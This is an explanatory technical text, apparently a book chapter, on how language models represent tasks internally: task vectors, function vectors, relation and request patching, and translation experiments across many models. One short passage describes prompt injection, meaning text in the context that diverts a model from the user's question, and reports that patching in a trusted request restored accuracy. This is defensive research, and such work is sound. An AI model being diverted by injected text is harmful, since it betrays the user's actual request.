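A model that has retrieved many facts about France still has to select the right one. The word "capital" names the relation in "The capital of France is", but a prompt can also convey a task through examples alone. Given "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", a language model answers "Yellow", although no word in the prompt names the task. Researchers call this ability in-context learning, and it requires no change to the model's weights. The model has to infer the task from the examples, and the result must be somewhere in its hidden states by the time it answers.

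### Compressing the examples into one vector

In 2023, Hendel and colleagues proposed that the model does this in two stages. If S stands for the examples and x for the new input, here "Corn", then

θ = A(S)

y = f(x; θ)

The earlier layers carry out A, which compresses the examples into a task vector θ, and the later layers carry out f. On this view θ does not depend on x, and the later layers need the examples only through θ. The architecture guarantees neither of these things, because attention at the final arrow can reach both "Corn" and all the examples at every layer. The experiment therefore had to separate the two stages:

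1. The model processes the examples followed by a dummy query, such as "Plum →". The researchers save the state at the last arrow after layer L.
2. The model processes only "Corn →", with no examples. At layer L, the researchers overwrite the state at the arrow with the saved one.
3. The remaining layers run as usual and produce an answer.

Using "Plum" as a dummy query keeps the real query, "Corn", out of the task vector. Information about "Plum" can still enter the vector, but it would push the model towards the wrong answer. Hendel and colleagues also tried blocking attention to the query, but this worked poorly.

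They tested 18 tasks with one-token answers on seven models, from Pythia 2.8B (32 layers) to LLaMA 30B (60 layers), and varied L. Accuracy peaked at a similar intermediate layer in every model, despite their different depths. As with the prompts about France and Japan, patching at too low or too high a layer does not transfer the task.

With the best L, the patched models kept about 80% to 90% of the accuracy they had with real examples. Without examples or a patch, they reached only 10% to 20%. The averages hide large differences between tasks:

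| Task and model | No examples | Task vector | Real examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital, LLaMA 7B (32 layers) | 0.28 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Letter to next letter, GPT-J (28 layers) | 0.16 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Last letter in a list, LLaMA 30B (60 layers) | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| English to Spanish, Pythia 2.8B (32 layers) | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.76 |

The vector replaced the examples almost perfectly on the capitals task, but on the Spanish task in the smallest Pythia model it recovered only about a third of the accuracy the examples gave.

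In these runs the later layers had no access to examples, so Hendel and colleagues also tested runs in which they did. They gave a model examples of one task and patched in the vector for another. When the examples put verbs into the past tense and the vector came from a prompt about "-ing" forms, the model produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time. When the examples showed how to pick the last item of a list and the vector was for picking the first, the model gave the first item 78% of the time. The later layers therefore rely mostly on the state at the last position and seldom infer the task again from the examples.

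The logit lens sometimes shows which task a task vector represents. In LLaMA 13B (40 layers), the top tokens for French-to-English translation included "English" and "translate", neither of which was in the prompt. In Pythia 12B (36 layers), the top tokens for capital cities were mostly single letters and words like "the", although that model's vectors also worked. Nadaf found similar cases in an instruction-tuned Gemma-2 model (42 layers), where some vectors nearly always worked but the lens rarely gave a correct readout.

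### Building the vector from attention heads

A task vector is a copy of everything at the last position, including information about the arrow, the dummy query and the format of the prompt. Todd and colleagues tried to isolate the part that carries the task. They concentrated on attention heads, since only attention can bring information from the examples to the last position. Their procedure has four steps:

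1. Choose a task, such as antonyms, and run the model on many prompts with examples of it. For each head, average the output at the last position over all the prompts. Most of what is specific to particular words should cancel out.
2. Run the model on prompts with shuffled labels, where "hot" might be paired with "slow" instead of "cold", so that the examples no longer show a consistent task. Replace one head's output with its average from step 1 and, as in causal tracing, measure the change in the probability of the correct answer.
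3. Average this change over many prompts and tasks, and keep the heads with the largest values.
4. Add up the average outputs of these heads for the task of interest. The sum is the function vector for that task.

Todd and colleagues kept 10 of the 448 heads in GPT-J and 100 of the 5,120 in Llama 2 70B. They used the same heads for every task, so the function vectors differ only in those heads' average outputs. In GPT-J, the selected heads were mainly in the early-middle layers and attended mostly to the answers in the examples, such as "cold" after "hot".

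To test a function vector, the researchers added it to the state at the last position about a third of the way up the network. The table shows average accuracy over six tasks, including antonyms, capitals and French translation:

| Model and layer | No examples | No examples, with vector | Shuffled labels | Shuffled labels, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, layer 9 of 28 | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
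| GPT-NeoX, layer 15 of 44 | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 70B, layer 26 of 80 | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

These figures count only inputs that the model answered correctly with ten real examples, so they measure how much of its normal ability the vector restores. When Todd and colleagues added an average of the whole state in GPT-J, as in their first experiment, the result without examples was only 9.5%. Hendel and colleagues got higher results with whole states, but they replaced the existing state instead of adding to it.

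Function vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. After text of the form 'The word "x", means', GPT-J gave the antonym of x in 1.5% of cases without the antonym vector and in 55.2% with it. With the French vector, the model sometimes wrote the rest of the sentence in French, not just the single word.

Todd and colleagues tested whether function vectors merely raise the scores of suitable output words. The vector for capitals, for example, gives "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris" when projected onto the vocabulary. They built new vectors that matched the top 100 tokens of each function vector but were otherwise free to differ. When the new vectors replaced the originals, accuracy without examples fell from 48.2% to 4.8% for antonyms and from 83.2% to 58.1% for capitals. Generally raising the scores of capital cities' names may therefore account for much of the effect in the capitals task.

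Some function vectors can be combined by addition and subtraction. For a list of countries, the researchers took three vectors: one for copying the last item, one for giving the capital of the first item, and one for copying the first item. Then they computed

last capital = last copy + first capital − first copy

With this sum, GPT-J named the last country's capital 60% of the time, compared with 32% when given ten real examples and 15% with a function vector extracted directly from the task. With a vector built the same way for translating the last word into French, it was right only 6% of the time, compared with 45% with examples. The vector therefore seems to have separate parts for choosing a word and transforming it in some tasks but not all.

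### From the example labels to the last position

Neither of these studies explained how the examples turn into a single vector. In *Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for intermediate steps. In the prompt "China is Beijing. Japan is Tokyo. Germany is", "Beijing" is the first position that can attend to a complete example. The researchers call the state at each example's answer a local task vector. The state at the last "is", which Hendel and colleagues had studied, is the global task vector.

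They tested the local vectors by patching them into a prompt with different examples and random labels. In LLaMA-7B (32 layers), this worked best at layers 6 to 10 on the capitals task, while patching the global vector worked best at layers 12 to 15. This is consistent with the model storing information from each example at that example's answer, then gathering it at the last position a few layers later.

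*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) found the same order using saliency maps. These maps estimate how much each attention link matters by combining its weight with how sensitive the model's error is to that weight. At layer 10, the answer tokens drew mainly on their own examples. At layer 12, the final arrow drew on all the answer tokens. Injecting a task vector worked best at the next layer.

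Zheng and colleagues found that this merging does not produce a usable vector for every task. They compared "knowledge" tasks, such as naming capitals, with categorisation tasks, where the model has to find an arbitrary rule. In one of these, the answer is 1 for strings longer than five characters and 0 for the rest. A single example raised accuracy on capitals from 0 to 70% in Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024), *Distributed Rule Vectors is A Key Mechanism*, an earlier version of the study. String length needed more than seven examples to pass 80%. The following results are for LLaMA-7B:

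| Task | Real examples | Global vector, one prompt | Global vector, averaged over prompts | Local vectors, one prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Person to religion | 0.87 | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| String length, random letters | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Digit of 5 or more | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.65 |

Guessing between 0 and 1 gives 0.50, so the global vector was of little use for string length. The local vectors recovered about half of the improvement over guessing that real examples provide. In another test, the researchers erased the states at the answer tokens. Performance on capitals held up until all of them were erased, but performance on string length fell gradually with each one. This makes sense if each country-capital pair identifies the same task, while each labelled string narrows down the boundary a little further.

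The contrast between the two kinds of task has exceptions. In Vicuna-7B, an averaged global vector scored 0.78 on the digit task, higher than the local vectors (0.66) or the real examples (0.71). Zheng and colleagues report that neither kind of vector works for all tasks and models.

Their evidence for merging in knowledge tasks is also indirect, resting mostly on the order of the layers and on attention patterns, and one result is hard to reconcile with merging. When they averaged the local vectors across the examples in a prompt and used that average at every answer token, accuracy on capitals in LLaMA-7B fell to zero. If the vectors at "Beijing" and "Tokyo" held the same task and little else, averaging them should have reduced accuracy much less. Perhaps each vector also contains a good deal of information about its own city.

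It is also unclear how abstract the local vectors become. Zheng and colleagues removed the directions that encode string length from the states at the answer tokens. Doing so in early layers hurt performance, but from about layer 13 it made little difference. They interpret this as a sign that the later states encode a more general rule. But the last position might already have received the necessary information from the answer tokens by then, in which case changing their states would hardly matter.

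Training does not always produce a compact task vector. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, trained small transformers from scratch on artificial tasks, including linear regression. In a three-layer model, a task vector reduced the squared error to about 0.25, compared with about 1.2 for guessing, but the model still did better with real examples. In deeper models, information about the task seemed to spread over several layers. No usable vector formed when the training prompts had a placeholder between input and output, the position where Hendel and colleagues had found their vectors. The researchers suspect that large language models use the meaning of the arrow in that position, which a meaningless placeholder lacks. They obtained much stronger vectors by adding a term to the training objective that rewards the model for using one.

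### Present throughout, usable at certain tokens

Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, asked where in a prompt a usable task representation exists. Their prompts put "Q:" before each input and "A:" before each answer. They ran two tests at each of these format tokens, using Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. They first tested whether a linear probe could identify which of 14 tasks the examples showed. They then patched the token's state into the matching token of a prompt without examples, to see whether the model would carry out the task.

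After at least one complete example, the probe was almost perfect at every format token. It stayed accurate on a smaller set of tasks that shared a vocabulary, so it was not just recognising words typical of each task. But patching worked reliably only with the colon just before the answer, and states from most other tokens restored almost nothing. Li and colleagues call such a representation "just-in-time" because the model forms it at the point where it is about to answer, rather than continuously as it processes the prompt. The main findings also held in three Qwen3 models.

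Here, the probe clearly found information that did not have the expected effect when researchers moved it. But the difference is partly one of degree, because moving the state of the colon after "Q" to the colon before the answer could partly restore the task. Probes trained on the other tokens also worked on that final colon. The representation of which task it is and the state that makes the model perform it seem to share some directions.

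Task vectors from prompts with more examples restored more accuracy, and the gains roughly tracked the model's own improvement from the extra examples. Counting the colours or fruits in a list of three words was an exception. On this task, a vector from 32 examples recovered less than half of the accuracy the model had with the examples themselves. Li and colleagues suggest that counting requires intermediate results that a single vector either does not contain or cannot make the model recompute.

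A vector can also represent only part of a longer task. When the model had to do the same thing to three words, a vector from the colon sometimes supported the whole answer. When the prompt combined different tasks, such as giving an antonym and then doing something else, the colon vector represented only the first. Vectors for the later tasks formed at the commas before their answers, but patching only the commas did not fully restore performance on those tasks.

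### Instructions instead of examples

People usually tell a model what to do in words, and the resulting task representation may differ from the one that examples produce. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, applied the function-vector method to short written instructions. The resulting vectors improved accuracy on prompts that contained neither instructions nor examples. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (32 layers), instructions and examples relied on sets of heads that overlapped only in part. Combining instruction vectors with example vectors brought an additional benefit, which suggests that the two do not carry the same signal.

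Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, found attention heads that are used for both instructions and examples. They projected each head's output onto the vocabulary, looked for words that describe the task, and called the heads that produce such words lexical task heads. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, head 25 in layer 16 gives words like "cities" for prompts about capitals, whether the prompt states the task or shows it through examples. For prompts about who makes a product, the same head gives "companies". On average over 17 tasks, 73% of a task's lexical task heads were the same for instructions and examples.

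To check that the heads affect behaviour, Yang and colleagues averaged the heads' outputs over prompts about capitals, scaled up the averages and patched them into a bare prompt such as "Japan:". Outputs from instructions and from examples had similar effects, while outputs from prompts about currencies did not lead the model to give capitals. Across tasks, the patches recovered between 10% and 90% of performance, so for some tasks most of the representation must be elsewhere.

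The strength of these heads' outputs also helps explain why a model can succeed with one wording and fail with another. The outputs were generally stronger in prompts that led to correct answers, and strengthening them corrected the model's answers to some of the prompts that had failed. An ambiguous example can bring in a competing task. In the prompt "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:", the intended task was to name the producer, but North Korea is both the producer of the Hwasong-6 missile and its country. The model answered "America" instead of "Dodge". In prompts of this type, the heads for the intended task were weaker and those for naming the country were stronger.

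The lexical heads are largely different from the 20 heads with the strongest function-vector effects in the same model, perhaps partly because the two groups are selected differently. Todd and colleagues' method averages a head's effect over all tasks, so a head that matters only for translation would get a low score. The lexical criterion is easy to meet and favours tasks with an obvious name. A head qualifies if, in at least 10% of the prompts, any of its top ten tokens is on a list of words for the task.

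A whole-state task vector can contain the outputs of both kinds of attention head. That may be why Hendel and colleagues found words such as "translate" in their vectors, while Todd and colleagues' vectors often gave typical answers.

### The same task in a different format

Because function vectors work in many contexts, researchers had often assumed that they represent the task itself, independent of how the prompt presents it. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) tested this in *Causality ≠ Invariance* with seven relations, such as antonyms and cause and effect. They presented each relation through English examples, examples in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions. They tested Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (7 and 72 billion).

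Open-ended and multiple-choice prompts for the same relation produced nearly orthogonal function vectors. In Llama 3.1 70B, vectors from the same format had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means orthogonal. Prompt format therefore shaped these vectors much more than the relation did. Todd and colleagues had tested their vectors on 20 other templates and in ordinary sentences, but none of these changes was as large as switching to multiple choice.

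Opiełka and colleagues then searched for heads whose outputs follow the relation. For each head, they compared the outputs for every pair of prompts and checked whether they were more similar when the prompts shared a relation, regardless of format. They called the sum of the highest-scoring heads' outputs a concept vector. These heads lie in similar layers to the function-vector heads, but few are the same. The top 20 heads of each kind had none in common in Llama 3.1 70B, one each in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 72B, and four in Qwen 2.5 7B.

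The difference is easy to see in an ambiguous prompt. Llama 3.1 70B received three examples of antonyms, then two of translation into French, and then the word "salty". It gave 49% to the start of the French translation and 2% to "sweet". The researchers added antonym vectors from each of the three formats and recorded which token gained the most probability:

| Where the antonym vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
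|---|---|---|
| English examples | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
| French examples | "su", the start of a French antonym, +31 | "sweet", +54 |
| Multiple-choice questions | an opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

The function vector carried over the language or layout of its source, while the concept vector favoured "sweet" every time. Concept vectors were usually weaker and had little effect on prompts without examples. Patching heads between formats again identified the function-vector heads, not the concept-vector heads. The models thus contain a fairly abstract representation of "opposite", but the heads that contribute most to producing an opposite use a representation tied to the format.

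### A task vector as one blended example

Why should a single vector be enough for some tasks and not for others? Dong and colleagues propose that an injected task vector works like one additional example, made by blending the real ones. They derived this for a simplified transformer without the softmax in its attention layers, trained to solve linear regression problems. Each example pairs an input x(i) with an output y(i) = W · x(i), where W is a matrix that defines the task. After training, the state at the final arrow contains two weighted sums, apart from constant factors:

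x* = Σ over i of β(i) · x(i)

y* = Σ over i of β(i) · y(i)

If the model then receives only the task vector and a new input x, it has a single example to learn from, in which x* goes with y*. Its prediction is proportional to

y* · (x* · x)

The term in brackets is a number that measures how similar x is to x*, so the prediction is always a multiple of y*. This means the model can only apply a matrix of rank one.

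A rank-one matrix cannot handle tasks that run in both directions, such as switching a letter's case ("a" to "A", "B" to "b"). Suppose that y = W · x and x = W · y for the same such matrix W. Both x and y are then multiples of one vector, so y = c · x for some number c. Applying W to both sides gives x = c · y, and therefore x = c² · x. So c must be 1 or −1, and the task can only be to copy the input or reverse its sign.

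Dong and colleagues tested the prediction on LLaMA-7B with ten examples:

| Task | One direction, examples | One direction, task vector | Both directions, examples | Both directions, task vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower case to upper case | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| English to Italian | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| Singular to plural | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.51 |

With task vectors, the model often produced the right letter in the wrong case. The vectors reached 0.98 on copying and 0.73 on antonyms, two tasks that already map inputs to outputs in both directions. Copying corresponds to c = 1, and Dong and colleagues treat antonyms as c = −1.

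The pattern of failures fits the prediction well, but the mathematics cannot apply literally to language models. A rank-one matrix also could not return a different capital for each country, yet task vectors work for capitals. In a real model, the later layers already contain the mapping from countries to capitals, and the vector only has to activate it. The account's claim that a task vector conveys about as much as one example is more plausible. A single example such as "a → A" is enough to suggest capital letters, but it does not show what to do with "B".

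If so, several vectors should work better than one. Dong and colleagues injected a separate task vector at every arrow in the prompt instead of only at the last. In Llama-13B (40 layers) with four examples, accuracy on the two-way tasks was 67.2% without any vector, 70.4% with one and 72.5% with a vector at each arrow. The gain is small but in the predicted direction. The same idea would explain why Zheng and colleagues' global vectors did poorly on string length, because a blend of a short string labelled 0 and a long string labelled 1 no longer shows where the boundary between them lies.

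## Swapping the task while keeping the subject

Most factual prompts, such as "The capital of France is", name the relation without giving worked examples. These prompts too produce a task representation at the last position, since patching the state from that position into "The currency of Japan is" can make a model answer "Tokyo". Researchers have tried this kind of swap with facts, stories, computer code and translation, and it usually works somewhere in the middle layers.

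### Transplanting a relation

Wang and colleagues found in their damage-and-repair experiment that in layers 4 to 15 of Mistral-7B-Instruct (32 layers, numbered 0 to 31), the last position carried the relation but not yet the subject. The experiment covered 3,500 subject–attribute pairs from 22 relations, in prompts such as "Given France, the capital of this country is". In the chat version of Llama 2 7B (also 32 layers), this relation-only stage ran only from layer 9 to layer 15.

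A repair shows that a state helps the model recover the answer to the same prompt, but not whether the state would work with a different subject. Wang and colleagues therefore transplanted states between prompts that differed in both subject and relation. At the last position, they overwrote the receiver's states with the donor's, from the first layer up to a chosen end layer, and recorded the answer. Then they moved the end layer up by one and repeated the test.

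This sliding transplant overwrites many states at once, but only the highest one affects the prediction. Earlier tokens cannot attend to the last position, so the lower states can influence the prediction only through the state at the end layer, which is also overwritten. The procedure is therefore equivalent to patching a single state, one layer at a time.

For each of ten relations, the researchers took 11 subjects, put one in the donor prompt and the other ten in receiver prompts, and then rotated the roles. They used only facts that the model could already recall. The results for countries and capitals were as follows, with layers counted from 1:

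| Transplant ends in layers | Receiver's capital ("Tokyo") | Donor's capital ("Paris") |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 0% | 0% |
| 5–8 | 7.5% | 0% |
| 9–17 | 88.3% | 3.5% |
| 18–32 | 3.3% | 94.1% |

The other nine relations, which included athletes' sports and the colours of foods, showed almost the same pattern. The model applied the donor's relation to the receiver's subject in 82% to 91% of cases when the transplant ended in layers 9 to 17, and gave the donor's own answer in 87% to 98% of cases when the transplant ended in a higher layer.

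The second row of the table is harder to reconcile with the repair experiment. In that experiment, the relation began to have an effect at about the fifth layer, yet transplants ending in layers 5 to 8 seldom changed the answer to one that fit the new relation. A likely reason is that later attention layers keep bringing in "currency" from the receiver's own tokens. A weak trace of the donor's relation can help repair a damaged prompt but be too weak to displace a competing relation.

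Wang and colleagues also inserted relation states into prompts that contained only a subject, such as "Given France,", so that no relation in the prompt competed with the inserted one. For most relations, the model then did about as well as with a full prompt. The exceptions included the constellation a star belongs to and the chief executive of a company.

In a third test, they inserted the state for "capital of" while the model processed questions about something else, such as "What is the currency of Germany?". Mistral gave the capital 86.5% of the time. Adding the words "Actually, I am asking the capital city" to the question worked only 15.8% of the time. That comparison probably overstates the advantage of inserting the state, since a model with 7 billion parameters may handle abrupt corrections badly.

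The main template puts the subject before the relation. When the relation came first, as in "Tell me that the capital of France is", the relation-only stage was less distinct. The relation still took effect in earlier layers than the subject, but by a smaller margin. For grammatical tasks such as forming the past tense, the subject took effect first. Its effect was clear from the first layer, while the relation's effect grew gradually. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because a model can apply a grammatical rule without first processing the word's meaning. Their method of isolating a relation does not work for these tasks.

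### When relation and subject compete

Agarwal got a different result for grammar in 2026. The study's prompts covered past tenses, plurals and comparatives as well as capitals, official languages and chemical symbols, and the relation controlled the output first in all four models. The two studies may not contradict each other, because Wang and colleagues looked for any rise in the probability of the right answer, while Agarwal looked for the first layer at which a patch changed the model's answer in more than 40% of cases. Agarwal's averages also combine several kinds of prompt and could hide exceptions.

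In Agarwal's simplest test, both prompts were about France. The donor prompt was about its official language and the receiver prompt about its capital, and the patch counted as a success if the model answered "French". But "French" is also the donor's own answer, so a success could mean that the patch had only copied it. Agarwal therefore changed the donor's subject as well. With Japan in the donor prompt, "French" shows that the model applied the donor's relation to the receiver's subject, while "Japanese" shows that it copied the donor's answer.

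| Model | Layer where the relation swap works best | New relation, old subject ("French") | Donor's answer ("Japanese") | Layer where the donor's answer takes over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B (28 layers) | 14 | 82% | 4% | 18 |
| Llama-3-8B (32 layers) | 14 | 79% | 0% | 18 |
| Qwen2.5-3B (36 layers) | 26 | 81% | 0% | 32 |
| Phi-2 (32 layers) | 20 | 86% | 11% | 24 |

The success rates are close to those in Mistral, although the best layer ranges from less than halfway up the network in Llama-3-8B to almost three quarters of the way up in Qwen. Patching in random vectors almost never produced either kind of swapped answer. States from unrelated prompts produced the relation swap in at most 3% of cases, so the effect in the middle layers depends on the donor's relation. In late layers, however, unrelated donors' answers replaced the receiver's more than 90% of the time, because the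 last position is by then so close to the output.

Agarwal cites as further support a separate competition between relation and subject, which peaked at the same layers. This adds little, because the competition also patched a donor with a different relation and a different subject into the receiver, so the two experiments were nearly the same and would be expected to agree.

### Requests and contexts

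The idea extends well beyond facts about countries. Variengien and Winsor (2023), in *Look Before You Leap*, divided prompts into a context C, such as a short story, and a request R, such as a question about it. They write the correct answer as R(C). Suppose that the donor prompt tells a story about Alice in London and asks for the city, while the receiver tells a story about Bob in Paris and asks for the main character. Patching the state at the last position from donor to receiver can then have three main outcomes:

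| Answer | In symbols | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Bob | R2(C2) | The patch changed nothing |
| Paris | R1(C2) | The donor's request applied to the receiver's story |
| London | R1(C1) | The donor's answer replaced the receiver's |

Variengien and Winsor call the middle outcome request-patching. To look for it systematically, they wrote 15 tasks in six areas: questions about stories, translation, factual recall, keeping track of quantities, completing repeated patterns, and finding a variable of a given type in Python code. Every request in a task had to make sense for every context, and different requests about one context had to have different answers, so that the researchers could tell from the output which request the model had carried out.

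They tested 18 models, from GPT-2 small with 125 million parameters to Llama 2 70B, and kept the 106 combinations of model and task in which the model answered correctly more than 70% of the time. For each combination, they patched every layer in turn, using 100 random pairs of prompts. They compared the probability of R1(C2) after the patch with the probability the model normally gives to correct answers. For example, if a model normally gives correct answers a probability of 0.80 and gives R1(C2) a probability of 0.56 after the patch, R1(C2) gets 70% of the normal probability.

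Request-patching kept at least 70% of the normal probability in 98 of the 106 combinations. In a blog post about the study, Alexandre Variengien adds that it kept more than 90% in 56 of them. These figures come from the best layer for each combination, so they show that a suitable layer nearly always exists, but not that the same layer suits every task.

In Pythia-2.8b (32 layers), patches below layer 13 did not affect answers about the stories. With patches at layers 15 and 16, the model carried out the donor's request on the receiver's story as accurately as it normally answers questions. With patches from layer 27 onward, it mostly gave the donor's answer. In every model that could do this task, the swap worked in a band of layers within about 40% to 80% of the network's depth.

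In Pythia, the accuracy of the swap rose from zero to its full value between layers 14 and 15, although a single layer is unlikely to be enough to interpret a whole question. Variengien and Winsor think that the model interprets the question at the question's own tokens, and that attention then copies the result to the last position. Variengien therefore warns in a post against treating these layers as the places where the computation happens.

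In most models, the best layer for the swap depended on the task, and it was earlier for simple pattern completion than for the other tasks. In Llama 2 70B, the largest model, the best layer was between layers 39 and 43 of 80 for every task. Size alone may not explain this, since the best layers in Falcon 40B were not clustered in the same way.

The swap also worked when the question came before the story in one prompt and after it in the other. The state at the last position therefore reflects the question's content more than its place in the prompt. The swap might not work across a larger change of format, such as the switch to multiple choice that Opiełka and colleagues tested.

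### Facts, patterns and the edge of the request

In most of these tasks, the answer is in the text and the model only has to find it. For factual recall, the model must supply the answer from memory, so the subject takes the place of the context. Variengien and Winsor could not use CounterFact for this because many of its relations fit only some subjects; an athlete, for example, has no capital city.

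The researchers built two new question sets instead. One asks about 94 countries, including their capitals and continents, and the other asks about the gender, nationality and continent of 243 well-known people. They kept only subjects for which GPT-2 could answer all three questions. Request-patching worked here too, so later layers can apply a transplanted request to facts the model has memorized as well as to a story in the prompt.

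Questions with few possible answers are a weaker test. If both prompts are about women and the donor prompt asks for the person's gender, "female" is correct for both, so you can't tell from the output whether the model applied the donor's request to the original subject or copied the donor's answer. Asking for a country's capital avoids this problem because each country has a different one.

Request-patching worked least well when large models had to complete a repeated pattern. The prompt lists pairs of meaningless strings, such as "etmNX:TzgIS", and later repeats "etmNX:", so the model should continue with the start of "TzgIS". The request is to find what followed "etmNX" earlier. Variengien and Winsor suspect that forming this request and answering it are both so simple that large models do them several times in parallel, in overlapping layers. No single layer would then contain the finished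 request without part of the answer. They did not test this explanation, but it would mean that a clean separation of the two steps into different layers depends on the task being hard enough to need it.

When the task is to continue a pattern, a patched state can carry over the specific letter to look up along with the general instruction to look one up. Variengien's post describes patching a state from the end of "A: Z, B: K, A: Z, B:" into the end of "B: 3, C: E, B: 3, C:", with more examples of the pattern before each. If the state represented only the general task of repeating what came after the same letter, the model should have answered "E", which followed C. It answered "3", which followed B in the second prompt, and B was the last letter of the first prompt.

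The request can include a particular item, here the letter B, when the model uses that item to find the relevant information. In "The capital of France is", the task is "capital of" and the subject is "France" because the relation reaches the last position before the subject does. Other prompts may split differently between task and subject, and a successful patch does not by itself show that the patched state contains only an abstract operation.

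The same patch can protect a model against prompt injection, in which text placed in the context diverts the model from the user's question. When Variengien and Winsor patched in the request from a single trusted prompt, Pythia-12b's accuracy on questions with such text rose from 15.5% to 97.5%.

### A division between layers, not between parts

If request and retrieval occupy different layers, a fixed set of attention heads and MLPs might do the retrieving. Variengien and Winsor looked for such a set in Pythia-2.8b. For each component, they replaced only the signal it sends directly to the output with the signal it sends there when the prompt asks a different question. They measured the component's direct contribution by how much this lowered the correct answer's score. They called a component important for a prompt if it accounted for more than 3% of the total effect.

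On average, two different prompts shared only 18% of their important components. Noise in the method explains little of this low overlap, because repeating the measurement on the same prompt gave an overlap of 83%. Comparing only prompts with the same question raised the overlap to just 23% for questions about the city and 56% for questions about the time of day.

The figure for cities is low because different heads retrieve the answer from the story depending on what the answer is. One head in layer 22 attended to the city and contributed strongly to the answer when the story was set in Cusco, but did little for other cities. A head in layer 20 did the same for Valencia. The layers at the last position still divide into a stage before the request is available and a stage after it, but the second stage does not consist of one reusable retrieval mechanism.

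This variety makes it more surprising that a transplanted request works. To check whether the patch forces the model into an artificial way of answering, Variengien and Winsor took stories with questions about the season and patched in a request for the main character's name at layer 16. The model gave the name with an average probability of 0.69. They then compared the model's components in the patched runs with those in ordinary runs, where the same stories came with a written question about the name.

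Attention heads and MLPs made similar contributions with and without the patch. After the patch, the heads' contributions were on average about 11% weaker and the MLPs' about 5% stronger. The sets of important components overlapped by 57%, far more than for two unrelated prompts but clearly less than for the same prompt measured twice. The patch seems to activate much, but not all, of the normal mechanism.

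Attention alone could not account for the result. When Variengien and Winsor kept the question about the season but forced every head to attend to the story as it would for a question about the name, the probability of the name was only 0.14, and the MLPs contributed much less than usual. The researchers suggest that late MLPs can still detect the original request and work against an answer that does not fit it, whereas replacing the whole state removes the conflict. They have not confirmed this, and the comparison covers only one model and one kind of question.

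### Output language and concept

Translation gives a similar experiment in which the output language acts as the task and the concept acts as the subject. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, gave Llama 2 7B (32 layers) prompts with five example translations followed by a new word. A typical donor asked for the Italian for "book", given in German, and the receiver asked for the Chinese for "lemon", given in French. They patched the state at the last position and averaged the results over 200 pairs of prompts:

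| Patched layer | Most likely answer |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "Lemon" in Chinese, the receiver's answer |
| 12–16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "Book" in Italian, the donor's answer |

The middle row corresponds to "Tokyo" because it combines the donor's language with the receiver's concept. Dumas and colleagues suggest that the state at layer 12 may contain something like a function vector for "answer in Italian".

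Fierro and colleagues found something similar when they patched states between factual prompts in different languages. At some layers, the state at the last position carried the output language but not yet the answer. In XGLM and EuroLLM, but not in mT5, the relation in the patched state also helped the model find the right answer for the receiving prompt's subject. The patching results agree with those of Dumas and colleagues on this point, although Dumas and colleagues cite the study as finding the opposite order to theirs.

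The table leaves out one combination, "book" in Chinese. To get it, Dumas and colleagues moved the patch from the end of the prompt to the last token of the word to be translated. They replaced the states there from a chosen layer upwards, so that later layers could not read the original word. When the replacement began at any layer from 0 to 15, the model translated "book" into Chinese. This patch changes the subject and keeps the task, which is the reverse of the relation swap.

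According to *Cross-Prompt Reuse of Entity-Replacement Responses* (2026), Wang and Xu found in 2025 that, in factual prompts, replacing a subject's representation in early and middle layers has nearly the same effect as changing the subject's name in the text. This held even when the new representation came from a prompt about another relation. One would expect this if the representation of "Japan" holds many facts about the country, not only the one needed to complete its prompt.

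These swaps do not prove that a concept is stored separately from the language in which it appears. The model might represent the German word for "book" in a specifically German way and use a separate German-to-Chinese procedure to translate it. Dumas and colleagues tested this possibility by averaging. Suppose that each state is the sum of a part for the concept and a part for the input language:

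state(i) = concept + language(i)

The average over several input languages is then

average state = concept + average of language(i)

Dumas and colleagues averaged the states for a concept from prompts with German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian input, then patched the average into the French-to-Chinese prompt. The probability of the right Chinese word was higher than with a state from a single language, so the averaging preserved the concept. If the model had a different representation of "book" for each language, the average would be a mixture that might correspond to nothing in particular, and no procedure for a single pair of languages would work on it.

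Averaging over different prompts with the same pair of languages did not help, so the benefit seems to come from the variety of languages. The main result also held in five other models, including Llama 2 70B and the multilingual Aya 23 8B. With an averaged state patched into a prompt for dictionary definitions, Llama 2 7B wrote definitions that matched the real ones about as well as those it wrote for an ordinary word.

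The test is good evidence against completely separate representations for each language. It cannot exclude some mixing, because the average would also work if the German and Spanish versions of "book" differed only slightly. Dumas and colleagues acknowledge this and note that they tested only simple words, not words specific to one language, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit" (the feeling of being alone in the woods).

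### Editing the operation, the operand and the language

Replacing a whole state changes everything it contains. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic made narrower edits in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used a second network to break the model's internal activity into features, each of which tends to become active for a recognisable concept. They then asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and found three groups of features, one for the operation (finding an opposite), one for the operand ("small") and one for the language.

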